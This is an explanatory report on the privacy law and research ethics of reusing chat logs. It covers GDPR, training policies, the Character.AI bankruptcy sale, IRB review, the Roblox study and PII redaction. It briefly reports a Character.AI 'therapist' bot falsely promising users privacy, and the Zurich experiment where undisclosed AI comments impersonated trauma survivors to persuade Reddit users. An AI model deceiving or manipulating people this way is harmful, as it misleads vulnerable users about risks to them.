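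The platform needs some of its own chat to train the abuse filter, but probably not 2 million messages. On this sample, the classifier from the earlier calculation would flag 18,000 of the 20,000 offending messages and 19,800 harmless ones. Annotators could label those 37,800 and a random 80,000 of the rest, which together make up about 6% of the sample. But the random 80,000 would contain only about 80 of the 2,000 offences that the classifier missed, which are the most useful examples for training a new version. User complaints would turn up more of them, with less intrusion on everyone else's privacy than reading the remaining 1.9 million messages.

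Offering an opt-out before training begins helps a company in the balancing step. Later objections are much harder to honour, because deleting a message from the sample doesn't remove its influence on the model. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne gave some weight to users' ability to opt out when it refused a consumer association's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. After a preliminary examination, the court accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis, noting that users could object or make their posts private. The decision helps a platform that wants to use chat from an open lobby, but it has little bearing on channels where players talk only to friends, where the ePrivacy Directive's consent requirement probably applies anyway.

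Sensitive data remains the weakest point because legitimate interests can't justify processing it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a partial solution in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. One new article would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, unless another law requires consent. They would have to give people an unconditional right to object. A second change would tolerate sensitive data that remains in a training set despite a company's efforts to avoid it, if the company removes what it finds or, where removal would take disproportionate effort, keeps it out of the model's outputs.

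The first change would mostly put into law what the authorities already accept. The second would matter more to the invented platform, which can't be sure of finding every mention of an illness in 2 million messages. Neither would loosen the balancing test much, and neither will take effect unless Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

### What chatbot companies' policies allow

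The largest AI developers train on users' conversations by default. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines how Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI disclose this. The Stanford team collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links, and opening a new account with each chatbot to see which notices a new customer sees. The researchers coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

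The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on chats by default. Anthropic had been the exception until it announced in August 2025 that it would switch from opt-in to opt-out. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot's interface. Neither Amazon nor Meta described a clear way to opt out. Business customers' data was generally excluded unless they chose to share it.

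The companies differed most in their policies on children. Anthropic accepted no users under 18, though it did not verify ages. Microsoft excluded minors' chats from training, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if the teenagers opted in. The other three did not mention any special treatment, so King and colleagues inferred that they probably train on older children's chats.

Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. Other companies may do this without mentioning it, though they would have good reason to advertise it. The study can only show what companies reserve the right to do, which may differ from what they actually do.

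A user who opts out of training can still contribute data to a safety classifier. Under the privacy policy that Anthropic introduced with its 2025 change, the company could use an opted-out user's conversation if its systems had flagged it for safety review. The permitted uses included improving the detection of harmful content and research on AI safety.

Such an exception is reasonable because people who misuse a chatbot would otherwise remove the examples a classifier needs. But flags are often wrong. At the error rates assumed for the invented platform, more than half of the flagged messages would be harmless, and the company could still train on them after the people who wrote them had opted out. A company that wants this exception should explain it next to the opt-out switch. At present, people may have to search for such details. King and colleagues found important facts about training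 scattered across secondary policies and help pages, six documents in OpenAI's case.

Opting out doesn't necessarily delete a user's chats. All six developers appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Anthropic normally kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out and for five years otherwise. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for three years, disconnected from the user's account.

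### Changing the terms after players have written

In the United States, platforms usually permit a new use of chat logs by rewriting their terms. Suppose the invented platform adds its third clause, which names training and research, in January. It can argue that players who keep chatting have agreed to the clause for their new messages, but it can't argue this for messages they sent in December.

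The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has objected to retroactive changes to privacy policies for over twenty years. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' information, began renting it to marketers, and then changed its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC treated applying the new policy to old data as an unfair practice. Under the settlement, Gateway had to get customers' express consent before again applying a changed policy to data it had already collected.

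In February 2024, FTC staff applied the same idea to AI, warning in a blog post that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changed its terms so that it could train on data it already held. Wired reported in 2025 that the FTC, under new leadership, had removed several other posts about AI from those years, so companies may reasonably doubt how eager it is to act on this warning. The post was never binding, but the FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices applies regardless of it.

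The invented platform has little need to train on messages written before players knew about the training, because it carries 10 million messages a day. It could replace its entire sample of 2 million with about five hours' worth of new messages, ideally drawn from several weeks to include different players and times of day.

Children under 13 have stronger protection under the federal children's privacy rule, which requires a parent's verifiable consent before a service collects their data. Amendments that companies had to follow by April 2026 require separate consent before the service discloses the data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC has said that disclosing data to train AI is not integral, so a parent's consent to a child using the chat does not cover disclosing the child's messages to a vendor to train its own models.

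A company that trains its classifier in house doesn't need the second consent, but the limits on storage still apply. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the government accused it of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and failing to delete some data when parents asked. Amazon's interest in improving its speech recognition did not justify keeping the data. No equivalent federal rule covers players aged 13 to 17, although some states have their own.

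Customers can sometimes make a company reverse a policy faster than a regulator can. In March 2023 the video-meeting company Zoom changed its terms to give itself broad rights to use customer data for machine learning. Hardly anyone noticed until a technology website wrote about it in August. Zoom first promised not to train on audio, video or chat without consent, but critics pointed out that one person's consent might cover a whole meeting. Within a week of the article, Zoom had ruled out using audio, video or chat to train its own or anyone else's AI models.

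Lawsuits are slower and depend on facts that customers can rarely see. A class action filed against the design software company Figma in November 2025 alleges that it opted customers into AI training by default and used their designs without proper permission. Figma denies training on customers' data without their authorisation and says it takes steps to de-identify the data it uses. In January 2025, a LinkedIn customer sued the company, alleging that it had used private messages for AI training, but withdrew the case within about ten days after LinkedIn denied doing so. Without a company's training records, outsiders have difficulty telling whether a suspicious change of terms reflects an actual change in practice.

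### Crisis Text Line and Loris

An organization may obtain consent and de-identify its data and still lose people's trust. Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers exchange text messages with people in distress, some of them suicidal. In 2018 it launched a for-profit company, Loris, which sold software to help customer service staff handle difficult conversations. The charity held a stake in Loris and gave it data from crisis conversations, after removing details such as names.

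When Politico reported the data sharing in January 2022, the charity said that users had consented and that the data was anonymised. Everyone who contacted the line received a link to terms that disclosed the sharing, and had to accept them before reaching a counsellor. The charity also hoped that Loris would bring in money for the crisis line.

Neither the texters' agreement to the terms nor the removal of their names resolved the objections. A person considering suicide is in no state to study a long legal document, and refusing the terms meant giving up the conversation. Removing names reduced the chance that someone would recognise a texter, but even perfect anonymisation would not have addressed people's anger that messages sent to a charity in a crisis had helped to build a commercial product for call centres.

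Three days after the article appeared, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. danah boyd, a technology researcher on the charity's board who had supported the sharing, wrote publicly that she had been wrong. The charity also used the conversations to train its own volunteers and to put the most urgent texters first in the queue. Most people who text a crisis line would probably want that, and the charity might have kept its supporters if it had used the conversations only for those purposes.

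### The sale of Character.AI

A company can also lose control of its logs altogether. Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, including some that present themselves as therapists and doctors. Its roughly 12 million monthly users spent an average of two hours a day on it. Its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set out to sell or license substantially all of its assets.

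Two days later, 40 attorneys general asked for protections for users' conversations in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Under American bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass personal information to outsiders, it can sell that information against the policy only if the court approves the sale after hearing from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser. Users' protection under this rule therefore depended largely on what the policy allowed.

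The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the company's policy "ambiguous" in a filing of 27 October. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) quotes the disputed passage, in which the company reserved a right to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets. The Trustee objected that disclosing information isn't the same as selling it. The company had also updated the policy on 1 July, when it was apparently already looking for a buyer. The Trustee wanted to know what earlier versions had promised and how the company had told users about the changes.

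The chatbots had also promised privacy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) opens with an exchange in which testers from two consumer groups asked a "therapist" character about privacy, and it replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company built and ran the character, and a lonely 15-year-old could easily have believed it. The improvised line was not company policy, though, and the company could argue that no sensible adult would treat it as such. Still, under the test in Calhoun, a specific assurance like this would at least make it harder to show that users had agreed to the sale.

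Character Technologies replied that the law didn't require an ombudsman because its policy permitted the sale, but that it was willing to accept one. On 30 October the judge, Brendan Shannon, encouraged the company to consider one but didn't order it to (*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*, 2026). He later ordered the appointment, and the U.S. Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), an announcement by Oregon's Department of Justice.

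Character Technologies picked an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was one day old and offered $10 million in cash in a signed contract. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the deal required a court order transferring chats and account data "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character Technologies made promises in the contract about users' consent and age checks, but these would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules after that. In *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, Rijo (2026) had found that an earlier template for the contract left out all nine conditions the states wanted.

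In the second half of November, a coalition that had grown to 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the plan. The coalition counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026). It argued that state law barred the sale of sensitive chats and chats that users had written as minors. It also quoted a sentence from Character.AI's policy that began "we do not sell personal information" (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Sale*, 2026).

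The package included the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. A moderation team creates such scores to decide whom to check, and knows, or should know, how often they are wrong. A buyer could receive the scores without knowing how often they are wrong, and use them for something else.

Jones argued that the court should pause the sale of the models as well as the data, because the company might have built the models from conversations it had no right to use. He conceded that the assets lose value during a delay. His argument is strong, because excluding a child's chats from a sale achieves less if the buyer still gets a model trained on them.

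In late November, Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder on condition that it name its backer, which turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the auction, which was set for 1 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai values the winning bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay another $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. The Trustee had noted in October that Disney's bid did not appear to include personal data.

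The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says existing users' chats are moving so that those users can keep using their accounts, and that no account of a user under 18 will go to Smirks and Pangs. That is a considerable concession to the states, but it may not cover everything they asked for. Someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 and has since turned 18 now has an adult's account, and so does a child who gave a false age.

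Shannon has not yet ruled on the sale itself. He is due to hear it on 7 and 8 December, and if he approves, the company expects to hand over the platform around the end of the month.

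## Getting research on chat logs approved

If the invented platform offers its 2 million messages to a university, the researchers usually need an ethics board's approval before they read any of them. In the United States this is an institutional review board (IRB), which has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. The board can reject a study, demand changes, or let the researchers go ahead without asking the people concerned for consent. Its main rules are the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations issued in 1991 and substantially revised in 2017.

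### When chat logs fall under the Common Rule

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A platform that tests a new filter only to decide whether to install it is probably not doing research by this definition. A study of how harassment spreads, written for publication, is research.

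A study involves human subjects if the researchers get information by interacting with living people or intervening in their surroundings, or if they use identifiable private information about living people. Information is private if the person can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it won't become public. A message to a friend meets this definition, but one in a lobby full of strangers probably doesn't, though the player may not expect anyone to keep a copy.

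Information is identifiable if the researcher can readily find out whose it is. Data falls outside this definition much more easily than it falls outside the GDPR's. If the platform replaces account names with codes and agrees never to give the university the key, federal guidance from 2008 generally treats the university's work as not involving human subjects. Under the GDPR, the same coded messages are still personal data when the platform holds them.

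| Project on the invented platform | Human-subjects research? |
|---|---|
| Staff test a new filter for the platform's own use | Probably not, because it isn't meant to produce general knowledge |
| A university studies coded messages and can't get the key | Probably not, unless the messages themselves reveal who wrote them |
| A university studies private messages with account names | Yes |
| A researcher joins a lobby and talks to players | Yes, because the researcher interacts with them |

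The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) reports that some commentators think this definition of identifiability is out of date because AI makes it easier to work out who someone is. The Common Rule requires federal agencies to re-examine the definition at least every four years.

### When secondary use is exempt

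Some research on identifiable private information is exempt from the Common Rule. One exemption covers publicly available information. Another applies if researchers record the information in a form that doesn't readily reveal anyone's identity, don't contact the people in it and don't try to re-identify them. Both can apply to children's data.

Whether something is publicly available can be unclear. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions that users had written for 5.8 million Character.AI chatbots. Nearly all were public, but in one part of the collection 2,889 profiles were unlisted. The researchers' software could still retrieve those pages, although their writers had chosen not to make them fully public. The researchers took more care with Reddit posts from a small forum about chatbot addiction, combining them with posts from other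 forums to make individuals harder to find.

Another exemption covers observing public behaviour, but it applies to children only if the researchers don't take part in what they observe. A researcher who silently watches children in a lobby might qualify, but not if they also play.

### Waivers and broad consent

If no exemption applies, the researchers need informed consent or a waiver. To grant a waiver, the board must find that:

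1. the study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations;
2. the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver;
3. they could not practicably do it with information that doesn't identify people;
4. the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare;
5. the researchers will give people further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

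The third condition should stop many requests for complete chat logs. A university that wants to count insults per lobby doesn't need account names. Even a study of whether a ban changes a player's language can use codes to link each player's messages.

For children, a separate part of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) also requires parents' permission and the child's own agreement. A board can waive these requirements too, on the same conditions.

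Broad consent, which the 2017 revision introduced, lets people agree in advance to unspecified future studies. Researchers have to describe the kinds of research, the information involved, the kinds of institutions that may receive it and how long they may keep it. They also have to warn people that they won't be told about individual studies, including some they might have refused. The board then does only a limited review, mainly to check that the new study fits the consent and protects people's privacy.

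The invented platform's third monitoring clause mentions "university researchers who study online behaviour", but it falls well short of broad consent because it gives no time limit and describes no risks. Broad consent must also be voluntary, so a person who refuses must not lose benefits to which they are otherwise entitled. A platform might argue that nobody is entitled to play its game, but a board would have good reason to reject that argument if the player has already paid for the game.

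If a person refuses broad consent, the board can't later waive consent for the use of that person's identifiable information. This rule rightly respects the refusal, but it also gives researchers a reason not to ask. If a platform asks all 100,000 people in its sample and 60,000 refuse, it can't get a waiver to use the identifiable messages of those 60,000. A platform that never asked could still seek a waiver for everyone.

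### Research under European law

The GDPR treats further use for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply suitable safeguards, such as using no more data than they need and replacing names with codes where possible. The platform could therefore share its lobby chat for a study without passing the five-factor compatibility test. It would still need a legal ground and, for sensitive data, an exception, usually explicit consent or a law on research. The ePrivacy Directive still protects private messages.

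Companies can use the research provisions too, but calling product development research isn't enough to qualify. Universities and funders usually require approval from an ethics board, as do some national laws, though the GDPR itself doesn't. Since October 2025, approved researchers who study risks such as harm to children have been able to request non-public data from the very largest platforms under the Digital Services Act.

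### Studies that boards don't control

The Common Rule mainly covers research that a federal agency conducts or funds, so a company that funds its own study usually doesn't need approval from a review board. State law sometimes covers more. Maryland, for instance, applies the federal rules to human-subjects research regardless of who funds it. Many journals also require ethics approval, so companies that want to publish have some reason to seek it.

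Federal oversight of universities has also narrowed. A university that does federally funded research on people has to promise in writing to follow the rules. It used to be able to tick a box extending that promise to all its research on people, whatever the source of the money. According to CITI Program's *OHRP Updates the Federalwide Assurance (FWA)*, HHS removed the box when it updated the form in March 2026, so universities can still hold all their researchers to the same standard, but federal officials will no longer oversee the research they include voluntarily.

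Facebook's emotional contagion study is the best-known case of research that did not go through review. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users, showing some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. Software counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic co-authors published the results in 2014. They stated that no researcher had seen the text and that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy.

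Cornell University's board had decided it didn't need to review the project, because Facebook ran the experiment and Cornell's researchers worked only with the results. After a public outcry, the journal that published the study printed an expression of concern. The journal accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the study had not fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. Forbes found that Facebook had added the word "research" to its data policy four months after the experiment.

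People objected to Facebook trying to change their mood without asking. Concern about strangers reading their posts would hardly explain the outcry, since the researchers apparently read none. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued in Nature that a board could properly have approved the study, because the risk to each person was small and asking first would have biased the results. But a board could still have required Facebook to tell the users afterwards.

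Involving an ethics board does not guarantee ethical research either. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them, which broke the forum's rules. Some of their accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a second model first estimated the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. The team's instructions to the model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

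The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. Because the old posts were public, merely collecting them might have been exempt in the United States, but that reasoning doesn't extend to using them to choose how to persuade the people who wrote them.

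### The Roblox study

The Arizona researchers Kaushik, Brown and colleagues (2026) recorded video of Roblox's chat window to find out which harmful messages get past its filter, and reported the results in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. They did not try to influence anyone. They covered four popular games, each in its 9+ and 13+ settings, and collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users, many of them minors, at an average of about 19 messages each. They recorded only public servers, and the videos showed the text that remained after Roblox's filtering. Because Roblox removes players who are inactive for 20 minutes, the researchers used software to operate the mouse and keyboard and to reconnect every hour to reach other servers.

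Neither the people in the chat nor the owners of the game servers had consented, which was a significant concern in the ethics review. The protocol went to the full board, so a majority of the members considered it at a meeting instead of leaving it to one or two reviewers. The board approved it on condition that the team report any changes within six months.

Two annotators labelled 2,000 conversations of 50 messages each. Kaushik and colleagues then tested four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on their own machines so that no chat went to a cloud company. The best model caught about 71% of the unsafe conversations, and about 32% of those it flagged were unsafe. It then flagged 7,254 conversations in the full collection. The team accepted this accuracy for ethical reasons. Keeping the chats on local machines protects the children, but a less accurate model puts more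 of their harmless conversations in front of researchers. The team didn't compare its models with any hosted ones, so nobody knows how much difference this made.

They give four reasons for proceeding without consent. People behave differently when they know they are being studied. Asking for consent in a chatroom doesn't work, because people throw the researchers out or hardly anyone agrees. Contacting 105,214 users afterwards would be impractical and could mean re-identifying them. Finally, they argue that the benefits outweigh the risks because they followed Roblox's terms of use, replaced usernames with codes, kept the raw recordings on a password-protected offline drive, quoted little and released no raw data.

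Good evidence supports the claim about asking. In an experiment published in 2004, James Hudson and Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology entered more than 500 chatrooms. They were thrown out 29% of the time when they said nothing and 63% of the time when they announced that they were recording the conversation for a study. When they invited people to opt in, 4 out of 766 did. At that rate, about 550 of Kaushik and colleagues' 105,214 users would have consented, probably including very few who were harassing or grooming anyone.

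These numbers support one condition for a waiver, because they show that a study based on consent is impracticable. They also count against another, because they suggest that many people in chatrooms don't want to be studied. Some of the 762 who didn't opt in may have just ignored an interruption from a stranger, but the jump in expulsions from 29% to 63% is harder to explain as indifference. A board that accepts a low response rate as grounds for a waiver should at least ask whether people didn't respond because they objected.

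The point about behaviour is convincing, since someone trying to get past a filter is unlikely to continue in front of a researcher. But it justifies not telling players only while the recording lasts. Afterwards, the team could have published a notice naming the games and dates without contacting or re-identifying individual players. Few children would have seen it unless Roblox or the games' creators displayed it, but the team could have asked them to.

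Following Roblox's terms is the weakest of the safeguards, because the terms mainly protect Roblox and following them doesn't replace getting the players' agreement. Kaushik and colleagues emphasise that they did no reverse engineering and entered no restricted servers. A reviewer should also have checked whether the terms allow software to operate an account. But breaking a platform's terms wouldn't automatically make a study unethical. If it did, any company could prevent an independent audit by forbidding it in its terms.

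The board also had to judge the risk. Strangers could already see these messages, so the main danger the study adds is a lasting, searchable copy that includes personal details and sexual messages involving children. If the board applied the Common Rule's conditions for a waiver, it must have found this risk minimal. It may have sent the protocol to the full board out of caution. The study's ethics appendix doesn't explain the board's reasoning or set a date for deleting the recordings.

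The team might have managed with a smaller collection. It stopped analysing harmful messages once further examples added no new categories, and it may have reached that point with far fewer than 2 million. Another part of the study followed 94 users whose messages Roblox had already filtered, so it needed more data per person.

A more serious gap is the delay in reporting children in danger. When the paper came out, Kaushik and colleagues were still reporting their findings to Roblox, including examples from recordings made in 2024 and 2025. Those reports may improve the filter, but they come too late to help a child who was being groomed on the day of the recording. The team could have run its model on each day's chat and passed urgent cases to Roblox or the authorities within hours, although the model misses more than a quarter of unsafe conversations and would not have found every case.

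On balance, approval was defensible. Roblox gives researchers no technical way to request this chat, the children in it stand to benefit from an independent test of the filter, and the team neither contacted them nor published their messages. But the board should have required a deletion date and a plan for emergencies.

### Data from a platform and data from volunteers

Researchers can avoid recording strangers if a platform gives them data. *XGUARDIAN* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) presents software that detects cheating in shooting games from the way players move their aim, and tests it on matches involving 5,486 Counter-Strike 2 players. 5EPlay, a company that runs its own servers for the game, supplied the data after removing identifying details. Its privacy policy allows it to share de-identified data for academic research in the public interest, but doesn't name this study. The University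 of Hong Kong's ethics committee approved the project.

This is better permission than the Roblox team had, and players on a competitive platform could reasonably expect research on cheating. Records of aiming also reveal far less about a person's life than chat does. But Zhang and colleagues published the raw data, while the Roblox team did not share its recordings. The platform had also supplied labels for who had cheated, which could damage a player's reputation if someone identified them. Players also can't withdraw their data once others have downloaded the files.

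Another drawback of relying on platforms is that they choose which researchers to help. A company has an obvious interest in better cheat detection, but much less in a study of the grooming that its filter missed.

WildChat is a large public collection of chatbot conversations that users agreed to release. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected them by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a website. Before chatting, visitors had to accept an agreement headed "User Consent for Data Collection, Use, and Sharing" and then acknowledge a second message. The first full release contained 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

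A visitor who clicked twice on a page about data sharing knew much more about what they were agreeing to than a player who once accepted a game's terms. Offering free access in exchange for data still puts some pressure on people who can't pay. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the free service may have attracted people with lower incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test the model's limits. The site required no account, which protected users' privacy but gave the researchers no reliable way to tell whether a visitor was 12.

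People who agree to release their conversations may not remember this when they later type something intimate. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in WildChat and alerted the dataset's maintainers before publication. Zhao and colleagues, who released WildChat, had used software to remove names, phone numbers and similar details, and have since redacted data when users asked. But they also published coded internet addresses and browser details, and warned that researchers could use these to link one person's conversations. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) later linked chats that seemed to come from the same user at different addresses, though it didn't try to identify the users. Few of the people who agreed to research use would have expected their chats to be linked in this way.

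People have a better idea of what they are handing over when they donate conversations they have already had. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited people with at least 100 ChatGPT conversations, explained the risks and obtained explicit consent before they uploaded their histories. They did not collect the file containing names, email addresses and phone numbers. This approach works well for chatbots, where one person wrote everything on the human side, but a donated game chat also contains the words of players who never volunteered.

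### Questions for a reviewer

Suppose a university asks its board to approve a study of harassment using the invented platform's 2 million messages. A reviewer should ask the researchers at least the following:

1. Could you answer your question with fewer messages, or with counts that the platform produces itself?
2. Which messages come from public lobbies, which from team chat and which from private channels? Permission that suits the lobby may not suit the others.
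3. What did the terms state on the day people wrote these messages, and could anyone refuse research and keep playing?
4. If you don't plan to ask for consent, have you tried asking a small group? What reasons did people give for refusing?
5. How many of the users are children, and how do you know?
6. If you find a child in danger or someone threatening suicide, who will act, and how quickly?
7. Who holds the key that links codes to accounts, and on what date will they destroy it and the raw messages?
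8. Will you publish the messages or share them with other teams? If so, what happens when a user asks you to remove theirs?
9. Will you change anything that users see, or write to them? If so, the board should review the study as an experiment on people.
10. Can the platform stop you from publishing results it dislikes, and can this board stop the study if you ignore its conditions?

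## Removing personal data from chat logs

Before a platform reuses its chat, a review board or the platform's own lawyers will usually ask it to take out personal data. The work has five steps:

1. Drop the fields that the new use doesn't need.
2. Replace account names with codes.
3. Find identifiers in the text of the messages.
4. Delete them, mask them with a label or swap them for invented ones.
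5. Check a sample by hand.

The first two steps deal with database fields and are fairly easy. Finding identifiers in the text is much harder, because players can type anything.

### Dropping fields and replacing account names

To train a harassment classifier, the invented platform needs the words of each message, the order of the messages, the channel and a way to tell speakers apart. It doesn't need email addresses, dates of birth, device IDs or IP addresses. It can usually replace the exact time with the number of seconds since the conversation began. Dropping a field is the most reliable step because it removes every value in that field.

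The codes that replace account names should be random. If the platform calculates each code from the account name with a fixed formula, anyone with a list of account names can apply the same formula and see which codes match.

The platform also has to decide how long a player keeps the same code. ToxBuster, the classifier built with Ubisoft, renumbers the speakers for every line it scores, so a harassment filter can use codes that change from match to match. A study of how bans affect behaviour needs one code per player throughout, but this links everything a player wrote and makes them easier to recognise.

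Kaushik and colleagues gave each player in their Roblox study a permanent code, such as user_00001, that stayed the same in every file. They had only text that software had read from video, sometimes wrongly, so they first had to work out who was speaking. Their script found the likely username in each line and removed role tags such as "VIP". It then converted the name to lower case, stripped accents, and removed everything except letters, digits and underscores. If the result was more than 90% similar to a name already on the list, the script treated the two as the same player. Lines without a clear speaker got the label "unknown".

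The 90% threshold can split one player into two or merge two players into one. By the usual measures, two names of *n* characters that differ in one character are (*n* − 1)/*n* similar. A single misread character therefore causes a split if the name has ten characters or fewer. In longer names the script corrects the misreading, but it also merges different players whose names differ by one character. "Shadowhunter1" and "shadowhunter2" are 92% similar, so the script could attribute one player's insults to the other. A platform that uses its own account IDs avoids both problems.

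Kaushik and colleagues also kept a separate file that links each code to a username, for internal auditing. Such a file is useful for tracing an error or finding the messages of a player who wants them deleted. But as long as it exists, the data is only pseudonymised, not anonymous.

Locking the file away reduces the risk, but the data is still personal data for the people who hold the file. It may not be for an outside recipient. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. Even deleting the file would not have made the Roblox data anonymous, because the researchers also kept the original recordings and players type names into their messages.

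### Three ways to find identifiers in text

Pattern matching uses rules to find text with a fixed form, such as an email address, which has some characters, an @ sign and a domain. Rules can also check payment card numbers by arithmetic, since most end in a digit that can be calculated from the others. This method is fast, takes little computing power and is very good at finding the formats it covers. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) gives scores of 100 out of 100 for rules that find email addresses and 95.5 for bank cards. However, rules can't find a name that isn't on a list, and they often mistake match scores or item codes for phone numbers.

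Named-entity recognition uses a model trained to label each word as part of a person's name, a place, an organisation or none of these. The model relies on the surrounding words, so it can find names that weren't in its training data. Microsoft Presidio, a widely used free toolkit, combines this method with pattern matching.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, an open-weight model released in April 2026, works in a similar way. It labels every token (a word or piece of a word) in a single pass, and OpenAI designed it to run on the user's own machine. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) lists eight labels: people (including usernames that identify someone), addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. There is no label for schools, employers or illnesses. Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking*, an open model for conversations, adds a ninth category for other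 personal information. With GLiNER models, users can type in their own labels, such as "school".

A general-purpose language model can follow much more detailed instructions. It can list the exact words to remove, which ordinary software then finds and replaces, leaving the rest of the message unchanged. It can also rewrite the whole text, which is a less controlled method. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used this second method on ChatGPT logs, with a prompt to remove both direct identifiers and indirect clues while preserving the medical context, tone and syntax.

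Language models can catch nicknames, initials and descriptions that the other methods miss. But they are slower, can give different answers on different runs, and may change the author's words when rewriting. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives the personal data before anyone has removed it.

### One short chat, three methods

Suppose a player in the invented platform's team chat asks another, "is this Jasmnie from Hillcrest High?", misspelling Jasmine. She answers, "yeah add me xX_kestrel09", then splits her phone number across two messages, "text me 202 555" and "0143". The table gives the likely results for a typical version of each method.

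| Detail | Pattern matching | Named-entity recognition | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jasmnie" | Misses it, even with a list of first names | May catch it from the words around it | Probably catches it |
| "xX_kestrel09" | Needs a list of account names or a rule for odd mixtures of letters and digits | Catches it if trained on usernames | Probably catches it |
| "Hillcrest High" | Needs a list of schools | Catches it if the model has a label for schools or organisations | Catches it if the instructions mention schools |
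| "202 555" and "0143" | Misses both halves | May catch the first half | Probably catches both if it receives both messages |

The platform can improve the first two methods by joining each player's consecutive messages before the search. It has to group them by speaker, because someone else may type between the two halves of a number. Split numbers are to be expected, because Kaushik and colleagues found that players deliberately break up forbidden content over several lines to get it past Roblox's filter.

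In an earlier version of the model card, OpenAI (2026) tested Privacy Filter on identifiers written in awkward ways. When line breaks split the identifiers, it caught 81% of the text it should have marked, but only 45% of what it marked was correct. In one example, it mistook pieces of a broken web address for a person's name. It caught 67% when people wrote digits as words and 63% when they added odd spaces.

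Privacy Filter also depends heavily on hints in the surrounding text. In a test with invented English examples, it caught 92% of phone numbers that came after a hint such as "this is my home landline number", 57% of those that came before the hint and 32% of those with no hint. In chat, the hint is often in another player's message, such as "whats ur number", so a platform should give the model several messages of the conversation together rather than one at a time.

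### Recall and precision

Two measures describe how well a redaction tool works:

recall = identifiers found / all identifiers in the text

precision = correct detections / all detections

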